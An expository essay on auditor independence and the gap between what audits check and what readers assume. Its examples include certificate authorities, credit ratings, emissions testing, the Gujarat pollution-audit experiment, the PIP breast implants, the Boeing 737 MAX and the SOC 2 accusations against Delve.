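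Certificate Transparency has made it easier to remove a large authority. Suppose a thief steals the signing key of an authority that serves half the web. In 2011, a browser maker would have had to choose between blocking all those sites and accepting whatever the thief signed. Now the browser can reject only certificates with timestamps later than today, which blocks any new ones from the thief while existing certificates keep working until they expire. Any false certificates the thief made earlier will be in the public logs, where their victims can look for them.

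Even so, half the web would have to move to other authorities within 200 days, or within 47 days from 2029 onward, and those authorities might not have the capacity. Software that ignores the timestamps would not be protected. Symantec's case shows that a very large authority can be removed, but nobody has yet tried to remove one as large as Let's Encrypt.

### Why browser makers can enforce the rules

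Authorities do not pay browser makers for a place in the root store, so a browser maker loses no fees when it removes an authority. It also has a reason to act, since a browser's credibility suffers when an authority it trusts fails, as Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* points out. Browser makers are not fully separate from authorities, however, because Google and Microsoft also issue certificates.

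Browser makers can also see much of the evidence, because the logs contain the certificates and authorities must publish reports on their mistakes. Anyone who notices a suspicious certificate can report it on Mozilla's bug tracker, according to Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement*. The public record lets root programmes distinguish an isolated error from a habit. Unmitigated Risk lists the habits that count against an authority, such as giving superficial explanations, repeating old mistakes and failing to make promised improvements.

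Browser makers know less about what happens inside an authority than about its public certificates. eMudhra said its weak keys had passed two rounds of audits, even though anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates. Mozilla had already decided it needed to know more. Its *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says ordinary audit reports give only limited information about the controls and tests behind their conclusions. Authorities that issue website certificates must also obtain a detailed report on those controls and tests for audit periods that start in or after July 2027.

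Browser makers can threaten an authority more credibly if they can withdraw trust gradually. If the only punishment were to break thousands of websites overnight, they would hesitate to use it, and authorities would know that. A cut-off date for new certificates mostly hurts the authority, because its customers can get their next certificate elsewhere.

### The objection to unelected power

A few companies can thus end another company's business without a trial or a vote. eMudhra's certificates protected India's income tax portal, and browser makers outside India decided whether those certificates would keep working. eMudhra's shares fell by 40% in two days, although it said website certificates brought in only 1% of its revenue. Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock lost their trusted status partly because Google no longer had confidence in them, a standard that leaves much to Google's judgement.

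Decisions to withdraw trust can be inconsistent. Unmitigated Risk notes that DarkMatter, a company linked to the government of the United Arab Emirates, was removed despite a clean record as an authority, while government-affiliated authorities with documented failures kept their places. The Brazilian authority ICP-Brasil, for instance, announced in August 2024 that it would stop issuing website certificates, but issued one for google.com that November. Public logs had shown its poor practices since 2020.

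A browser maker controls only its own default list of trusted roots. Users and companies can tell Chrome to keep trusting a root that Google has rejected. This works well for a company's internal network, but it does little for an authority that sells certificates to public websites, because the authority can't ask every visitor to change a setting.

Browser makers also give reasons in public and sometimes change their plans. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* describes how comments from authorities influenced a limit on how long a root may stay in Chrome's list. Such consultation makes arbitrary rules less likely, but it does not give a distrusted authority anyone independent to appeal to.

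Public institutions would not necessarily protect users better. In the DigiCert case, the court issued its order less than eight hours after DigiCert learned of the request. The order protected one customer, Alegeus, from disruption, and the dispute ended within days. Alegeus and DigiCert were the only parties, and nobody represented the people who might encounter a false certificate. Legislators could take a broader view, but governments run or influence some of the authorities they would be judging. Unmitigated Risk warns that the EU's revised law on electronic identification, eIDAS 2.0, could restrict browsers' security measures.

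The case for leaving the power to withdraw trust with browser makers is therefore strongest in emergencies such as eMudhra's weak keys, where the proof was mathematical and the response was urgent. It is weaker for decisions based on several years of poor conduct, because an independent body would have time to hear an appeal before the cut-off.

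## Independence when the audited party chooses and pays

Browser makers are free to remove a certificate authority partly because authorities pay them nothing. Most auditors, by contrast, depend on the company they examine, which picks them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no audit market without this *auditee pays* arrangement. Their examples of it include audits of company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets.

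An auditor is *independent* if it loses nothing by reporting bad news. Otherwise, it might lose next year's fee, a consulting contract with the same client, or work from other companies that don't want a strict auditor. A fully independent auditor gains nothing by approving a false claim, so *F* in the gatekeeper's inequality is zero. Few auditors reach that point, so independence is a matter of degree.

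An auditor can be competent enough to find a leaking pipe but too dependent on the client to report it. The resulting report looks as clean as one from an auditor who missed the leak, but better training would help only the auditor who missed it.

Separate ownership does not make an auditor independent, because a firm that shares no owners or directors with its client may still get a third of its income from that client. A company's own safety inspector may be freer to report bad news than the outside firm if the company can't dismiss her or cut her pay. Separate ownership does remove one motive for leniency, a share in the client's profits. It is also easier to check than an auditor's fear of losing a client, because owners appear in a share register.

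### Shopping for a verdict

When the audited party chooses and pays its auditors, the results can be misleading even if every auditor is honest. If a manufacturer has an unsafe product and each auditor has a 70% chance of failing it, a single audit will pass the product 30% of the time. If the manufacturer hires three auditors whose errors are independent, the chance that all three fail the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The product therefore gets at least one pass about 66% of the time, and the manufacturer can show customers only that pass.

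| Auditors asked | At least one pass, if each fails the product 70% of the time | At least one pass, if each fails it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

An audited party gains less by shopping around for an auditor when audits are more reliable. It gains nothing if all the auditors use the same method and always agree, though they may then all make the same mistakes.

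When a manufacturer shops for a favorable auditor, the harm to the customer depends on what she knows. Suppose half of all products are unsafe, and each auditor independently passes 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. If the customer knows that the manufacturer asked only one auditor, a pass leaves a 25% chance that the product is unsafe. If the manufacturer asks three and shows only the best result, the chance is 40%. If she could also see that the other two auditors failed the product, she would put the chance at 94%. Publishing every verdict would therefore make shopping pointless, even if the manufacturer still paid the auditors.

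Shopping for auditors also changes which ones survive. Even without bribery, a manufacturer that has found a lenient auditor will go straight to it the next year, and strict auditors will lose clients.

### Two theories of inflated credit ratings

Economists have studied the problem most closely for credit rating agencies, firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The *issuer*, the company that sells the bond or other investment, usually pays for the rating. Many complicated investments that had received the highest grade collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

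But issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone doesn't explain why ratings became inflated only later. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) attributed the change to the growing complexity of the investments. Their model assumes that each agency gives its honest, unbiased opinion and that issuers can choose which opinion to publish. The agencies largely agree about a simple investment, so the issuer has little to choose from. When an investment is complex, their opinions differ more, and the most favorable one is further from the truth. The result also depends on some investors not allowing for this selection.

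Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, let the agencies lie as well. With a single agency, their model has four steps:

1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It studies the investment, forms an imperfect opinion on whether it is good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating.
3. The issuer pays the fee only if it wants the rating published.
4. Investors see the rating, or see that there is none, and decide how much to buy.

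An issuer won't pay to publish a bad rating, because it would only lower the price that investors offer. The agency therefore earns its fee only when it proposes a good one. What restrains it is the business it will lose if the investment defaults and investors discover that it had privately thought the investment bad. Let *e* be the chance that its private opinion is right, *d* the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* the value of its future business. The agency tells the truth only if

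fee < *e* × *d* × *R*.

For example, a rating agency might be right 80% of the time and have $50 million of future business at stake. If bad investments default 25% of the time, inflating a rating has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.25 × $50 million, or $10 million, so a $3 million fee doesn't make it worthwhile. In a boom, bad investments might default only 5% of the time. The expected cost then falls to $2 million, which is less than the fee, so inflating the rating becomes profitable.

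In the model, investors are either sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, or trusting and take ratings at face value. If all investors were sophisticated, nobody would pay extra for an inflated rating. Sensible investors can also be trusting. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has little reason to check ratings, and some managers may buy only highly rated investments because regulations require it.

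Bolton and colleagues found that, for a broad range of assumptions, two rating agencies serve the market worse than one. A second opinion could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to find a favourable one. The harm comes from this shopping rather than from each agency lying more under competition. A monopolist can earn more in the short run from an inflated rating, although it also has more future business to lose.

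The main model treats the value of future business as fixed, though the result also holds in a two-period version where reputation arises from later profits. The model also assumes that after a default, investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake. Real investors often can't, so the model probably overstates how well reputation restrains the agencies.

Bolton and colleagues also use their model to assess which reforms would work. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. That removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still hide ratings it dislikes, so Bolton and colleagues would also require the publication of every rating. Because an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into getting the rating right, they suggest oversight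 of its methods as well.

### Ratings and car inspections in practice

Two comparisons fit these models. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that had issued them, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, a difference in competence between agencies can't explain this result.

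Competition has been harder to study, but the main finding agrees with the theory. According to Bolton and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings rose and their quality deteriorated where the third agency, Fitch, became a greater competitive threat to the two established ones. This is a correlation, and other changes during Fitch's growth could explain part of it.

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and car owners choose the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect, but the effect was still positive up to the sixth. Facilities in more competitive areas were also more likely to lose the customers whose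 cars they failed.

Bennett and colleagues argue that differences between cars, such as people in areas with many garages driving cleaner ones, are very unlikely to explain the pattern. The change in testing methods supports them. Garages test cars built before 1996 by measuring exhaust from the tailpipe, and a mechanic can manipulate the result by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. From 2004, the state had garages test newer cars through the cars' onboard computers. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, a difference that cleaner cars alone would not produce.

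Newly opened facilities were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. They had few regular customers and a poor chance of survival. Because the state restricted prices, they could not compete by offering discounts, and a lenient test was one of the few ways they could attract customers. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A garage that does this risks its licence for a small test fee, but most garages also repair cars, and a loyal customer may bring in thousands of dollars of work a year. Regulating the price of the test therefore does not make the garage independent, because the owner of a failing car can still take her repair work elsewhere.

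### The experiment in Gujarat

Unlike the studies of ratings and garages, which observed existing markets, Duflo and colleagues changed one. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where a court had introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples of its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

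The system had several safeguards on paper. Each four-person team needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could take away the licence of a firm whose reports were inaccurate. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator did little more than formally review the reports because it did not believe them.

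Audit prices suggested that many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system with four changes:

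1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete for the same clients.
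4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of these plants, without having warned the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what the engineers measured at the same plant soon afterwards.

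| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over re-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while re-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. The re-checks showed no such cluster, as they would have if plants had been cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently saved the cost of proper measurement by writing down a number slightly below the limit for clean and dirty plants alike.

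The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. It did not end them, as the remaining cluster of particle readings shows.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. This matters because more honest firms might have volunteered for the reformed system. The same firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants than at the others. The result also bears on a claim, cited in the study, by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The firms in Gujarat became much more truthful when their incentives changed, but random assignment also broke up long relationships with clients, so the experiment doesn't show that better incentives would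 be enough while such relationships continue.

About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a typical year, some because they had closed or because they disputed that the rules applied to them. This could have biased the comparison if different kinds of plant dropped out of each group. The main result on false compliance remained largely unchanged after statistical corrections for this possible bias.

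### Less pollution, mostly from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had not submitted reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

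Average pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the plants furthest above the limits cut their pollution most. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. More truthful audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave plants slightly over the limit.

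The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group contribute to the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine, such as the plants' records of earlier violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

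### Why the parts cannot be separated

Each reformed plant received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have required far more plants.

The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, a lenient auditor will attract more plants. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets them charge too little, they can't afford to take samples. If it pays them more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings, or also take a side payment from the plant. Re-checks without random assignment leave an auditor under pressure from both the regulator, which wants accuracy, and the client, which may want something else.

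Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect pay. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect separate from the other reforms, unless something else changed for the reformed plants at the same time.

During the final round, auditors who had recently had a plant re-checked began to report more accurately at plants under the old system, where clients still chose and paid them. They had probably realised that someone might now check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that surprise re-checks can help even without changing how auditors are paid.

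The Gujarat experiment therefore supports the package much better than any single part. It doesn't show, for instance, that central payment alone would work. The study also covered only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Can reputation and liability do the job?

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that reputation, liability and licensing keep auditors honest. This argument has some support even in Gujarat, where related research by Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

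But a reputation wins an auditor business only if it appeals to whoever chooses the auditor. When the audited party chooses, a reputation for leniency can also win business, and the prices in Gujarat suggest that many plants wanted leniency. The threat of losing a licence was also weak, because the regulator hardly examined the reports and so the chance of exposure, *p*, was close to zero.

Re-checks change *p* directly. If an auditor invents one reading at each of ten plants, and every reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one invented reading is re-checked is about 89%. A single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from day to day, but repeated mismatches in the plant's favour are much harder to explain that way.

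The American reforms after Enron went partway in this direction. The new oversight board could investigate and fine auditors, which raises *p*, and the limits on selling consulting services to audit clients reduce *F*. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. That seems a little harsh on the American reforms, since Duflo and colleagues' own evidence suggests that re-checks may help even when clients keep control.

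Random yearly assignment, as in Gujarat, would also be costly for large companies. A pollution auditor can start work at a new plant with sampling equipment and a day's visit, but a financial auditor first has to learn how the client keeps its books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such cases. A longer assignment gives the auditor time to become attached to the client, but if someone other than the client decides whether to renew it, the client can't threaten to leave.

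New auditors have the least reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to certify too favourably. Langenbucher makes this point about specialist firms that have recently begun to audit AI systems and have few clients and no long record to put at risk. New garages in New York behaved in much the same way.

### Where auditee pays does most harm

Websites also choose and pay their certificate authorities, but shopping for a favorable verdict is a small problem there because honest authorities will agree on who controls a domain, and browser makers can see and punish careless work. The risk is greater where honest verifiers can disagree or where no one can detect and punish careless work.

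The risk that an auditor will favour the client who chooses and pays it is greatest when honest auditors could disagree, the client can discard an unfavourable report without anyone knowing, and nobody repeats the audit. The risk is higher still when failures take years to appear, because by then the auditor has collected many fees and the people responsible may have left.

The conflict of interest is also worse when a few clients provide most of the income. Bolton and colleagues quote figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission on investments built from risky American mortgages. In one sample, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals, and in another, which covered more complex products, 11 firms arranged 92%. A rating agency that displeased one of these firms could lose a large share of its business. Spreading the work among more agencies would not necessarily help, since each firm would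 have more agencies to choose from.

Regulators can increase the risk of false reports by raising the penalty for failing an audit. A plant's owner will pay much more for a pass if failing means losing electricity than if it means receiving a letter. A heavier penalty encourages owners to clean up when auditors are independent, but when auditors depend on the plants they audit, it also raises the price of a false report, and some owners will find that cheaper than new filters.

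## What an audit covers and what its readers assume

An accurate audit report can mislead its readers, even when the auditor has nothing to gain from falsifying it. Suppose a hospital wants to buy infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. An auditor visits the factory and correctly reports that it has a sound written procedure for testing pumps. From this, the hospital's buyer concludes that the pumps give the right dose, which the auditor did not check.

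This gap between the claim checked and the claim relied on can exist even when the auditor is honest, competent and fully independent. The gap is smaller when the two claims tend to be true or false together. A check is useful to the buyer only if a good pump is more likely to pass it than a bad one.

Suppose 2% of manufacturers secretly use a dangerous material. An auditor who reads only documents finds them in order at 90% of honest manufacturers and 95% of dishonest ones, who take more trouble over their paperwork. A manufacturer that passes then has a 2.1% chance of being dishonest, slightly more than before the audit, although the auditor made no mistake about the documents. If the auditor instead tested the material, passed every honest manufacturer and missed the dangerous material 5% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.1%.

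### Four forms of the gap

| Form | What the auditor correctly finds | What the buyer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The factory has a sound procedure for testing pumps | The pumps work |
| Wrong time | Pumps made in March gave the right dose | The pump that arrives in November will too |
| Wrong source | The manufacturer's test results are within the limits | The auditor measured the pumps |
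| Wrong level | The motor turns at the right speed | The whole pump gives the right dose |

Auditors often have good reasons to examine documents and procedures instead of products. A factory's *quality system*, the procedures it uses to control materials and catch mistakes, affects every pump it makes, while a test covers only the pumps tested. But procedures don't protect anyone if the staff ignore them. DigiNotar had passed its audits, but its documents described a well-divided network that it did not have in practice.

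An audit's age matters most for products that change often. If a manufacturer updates its pump's software every week, and each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a dosing fault, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the year's 52 updates has introduced one, and the buyer may still be looking at last year's report.

When the evidence comes from the organization being audited, the auditor can check whether it is complete and consistent but not whether it is true. Financial auditors have long dealt with this by asking a client's bank directly for an account balance instead of accepting a statement from the client.

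A system can also be flawed even if each of its parts passes its own test. For example, a pump's sensor and alarm may both pass, but if the alarm depends on the sensor, it won't sound when the sensor breaks.

### The PIP breast implants

In 2008 a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Two years later it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts. Schmitt had her implants removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, for €40,000. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) reports that PIP had appointed TÜV to audit the factory's quality system.

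European law at the time let the manufacturer itself declare that its implants met the legal requirements, provided a notified body such as TÜV had approved its design file and quality system. The manufacturer could then print the CE mark on its products, with the notified body's number beside it. A surgeon or patient who saw that number could easily have assumed that TÜV had tested the implants.

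TÜV Rheinland visited the breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV announced all the visits in advance, and it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from TÜV. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

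TÜV therefore mostly checked PIP's procedures when it should have checked the implants, and it relied on what PIP chose to show its inspectors. Schmitt argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud if it had reviewed PIP's records, made surprise visits and tested products, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Her point about the records is strong, because an auditor can compare the amount of approved silicone a factory bought with the number of implants it sold, and a large shortfall is hard to explain innocently. PIP could also have forged invoices, but the supplier's records would have contradicted them.

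The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of medical devices, but that national courts must decide whether those users can sue them directly. According to the European court's press release, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine business records, but it did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

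Notified bodies must test a device only when they have evidence of a problem. This spares them from treating every client as a suspect, which would be expensive and usually pointless. But an auditor that never tests a device is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to test one, so the first warning will probably come from surgeons who have to remove ruptured implants.

National courts disagreed about who should bear the loss. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to victims, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, France's highest court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris appeal court again found TÜV at fault in 2021. German courts at first consistently rejected such claims. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's in June 2017 because it found no evidence that TÜV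 had reason to suspect PIP. But in another case in 2020, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

If the auditor is liable, it has a reason to check the claim that patients rely on, although it will charge manufacturers more for the extra work. If it is not liable, patients bear the losses when a claim it didn't check turns out to be false, and few of them know who the auditor is.

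### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) explains that this was an amended type certificate, which extends an earlier approval, because the MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original 737. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and that another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after six minutes in March 2019, killing 157.

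Both aircraft had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. It acted on a reading from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it.

American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, though a passenger who knew that the FAA had certified the aircraft might have pictured government engineers examining every part of it. At Boeing, company employees reviewed designs and test results and decided on the FAA's behalf whether these met the rules. The FAA kept some decisions for itself and could take back others. Boeing paid the employees' salaries, which created the usual conflict between an auditor's duty and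 income.

Delegation makes sense because Boeing employs far more aircraft engineers than the FAA could hire, and they know the design better than any outsider. If government engineers had to check every calculation, the FAA would need a much larger staff or would have to examine each one less carefully. But delegation works only if the employees who do the checking tell the FAA about problems that the company would rather keep quiet.

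*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a test that the FAA did not hear about, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew of it. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

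In 2016, during development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail and allowed it to act at lower speeds. The transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA test-flight staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those engineers had studied an earlier, weaker version of MCAS, so even a careful assessment would have been out of date.

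The tests were also too narrow. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS activation without also simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor set off several other alerts, which the test pilots had not faced and which made it harder for the crews to work out what was wrong.

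Pilots had little chance of correcting these assumptions. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that House committee staff found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, and hid the existence of MCAS from pilots.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the committee staff, who blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly.

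The finding that important information did not reach the FAA has support beyond the committee's majority, however. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, so it is less clear how far individuals were to blame.

By the committee's account, the FAA's supervision was also poor, so it is not a clean example of an honest auditor misled by the subject's evidence. But closer review of the documents it received would not have revealed a test that those documents left out.

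### Security reports and the Delve accusations

Companies that store other people's data often have to show their customers a *SOC 2* report, an accountant's opinion on the procedures a company uses to keep data secure, available and private. A Type I report covers the design of these procedures on a single date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy podcast from the American accountants' professional body, AICPA, explains why such a report is not a certification, though customers often treat it as one. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary published on Mondaq, adds that some readers take a SOC 2 report as assurance that a company is secure now.

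The scandal in the title concerns Delve, a start-up that sold software to help companies obtain such reports quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of fraud. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms approved them without real examination. The author was a former client, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026). The founders denied the accusations and called them a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

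These are accusations, and The Tech reports no finding by a court or regulator. Some facts are less disputed. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch article of 4 April 2026, writes that Delve's chief executive admitted the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network. These steps suggest that Delve doubted some of the auditors, but they are not an admission that anyone invented evidence.

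Delve attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could be an innocent explanation for identical descriptions of a password policy, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems.

AICPA takes much the same position. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warns of audits that use the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, though it names no firm. AICPA does not consider such audits to meet professional standards. In May 2026 it told the accountants who review other firms' work that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. It said reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, should usually compare about five files from different partners.

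An individual customer can't make this comparison, because companies normally share SOC 2 reports in confidence. If the reports were public, as certificates are in the transparency logs, anyone could notice that hundreds of companies had the same results. But attackers would also learn a good deal about each company's defences.

The software companies that sell these services can also constrain auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns of contracts that limit an auditor's freedom to decide the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. Under such a contract, an honest accountant may correctly assess all the evidence she sees, but the software company chooses that evidence.

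If the accusations against Delve are true, its clients were misled about what their audits covered and passed the mistaken belief on to others. The Tech notes that some of them handle medical data and may have wrongly believed they were following the law. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that at least one listed company reportedly told investors it was "SOC 2 Type II audited" on the basis of a Delve report. The investors would then have relied on the company, which relied on the auditor, which may have relied on Delve.

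### Ways to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is for the auditor to state clearly what she did and did not examine. TÜV could have stated on its certificate that it had tested no implants. Some proposals for AI audits go further and would give each report a level showing how deeply the auditor looked. Mondaq suggests that readers of SOC 2 reports ask which systems the auditor covered, when the tests took place and what has changed since.

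A clear statement of what an audit covers helps a careful buyer but not someone who sees only a mark on a box. Many people overestimated Companies House's checks despite the notice on its old website, and a patient in an operating theatre has even less opportunity to read such a notice.

Surprise inspections make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a deception. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes how the 2017 judgment left it unclear whether notified bodies had to make them. Under the EU's newer medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, notified bodies must visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and normally test a sample of products. Under that rule, PIP would have faced at least two unannounced visits during the ten years in which TÜV announced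 its inspections.

Five years is still a long time for patients to be receiving a dangerous implant. Unannounced inspections are also better at finding a hidden barrel of silicone than at finding a mistaken assumption in a safety analysis, because the assumption will be there whether or not the inspector gives notice.

Testing products directly avoids relying on documents, but the result depends heavily on how many are tested. If 10% of a factory's implants contain the wrong silicone, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 18%. Testing may also destroy the product, which discourages large samples. And a test finds only the faults it is designed to detect. An inspector who stretched PIP's implants to measure shell strength might have learned nothing about what was inside.

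The auditor can also attach conditions to her opinion, such as a version of the pump's software, a type of tubing and an expiry date. Certificates under the EU medical device regulation last at most five years. An expiry date is easy to check but has little to do with whether the product is still safe, since the product may become unsafe a week after the audit or remain unchanged for a decade. The software version and tubing type are more relevant, but a nurse may have no way to tell which version is running.

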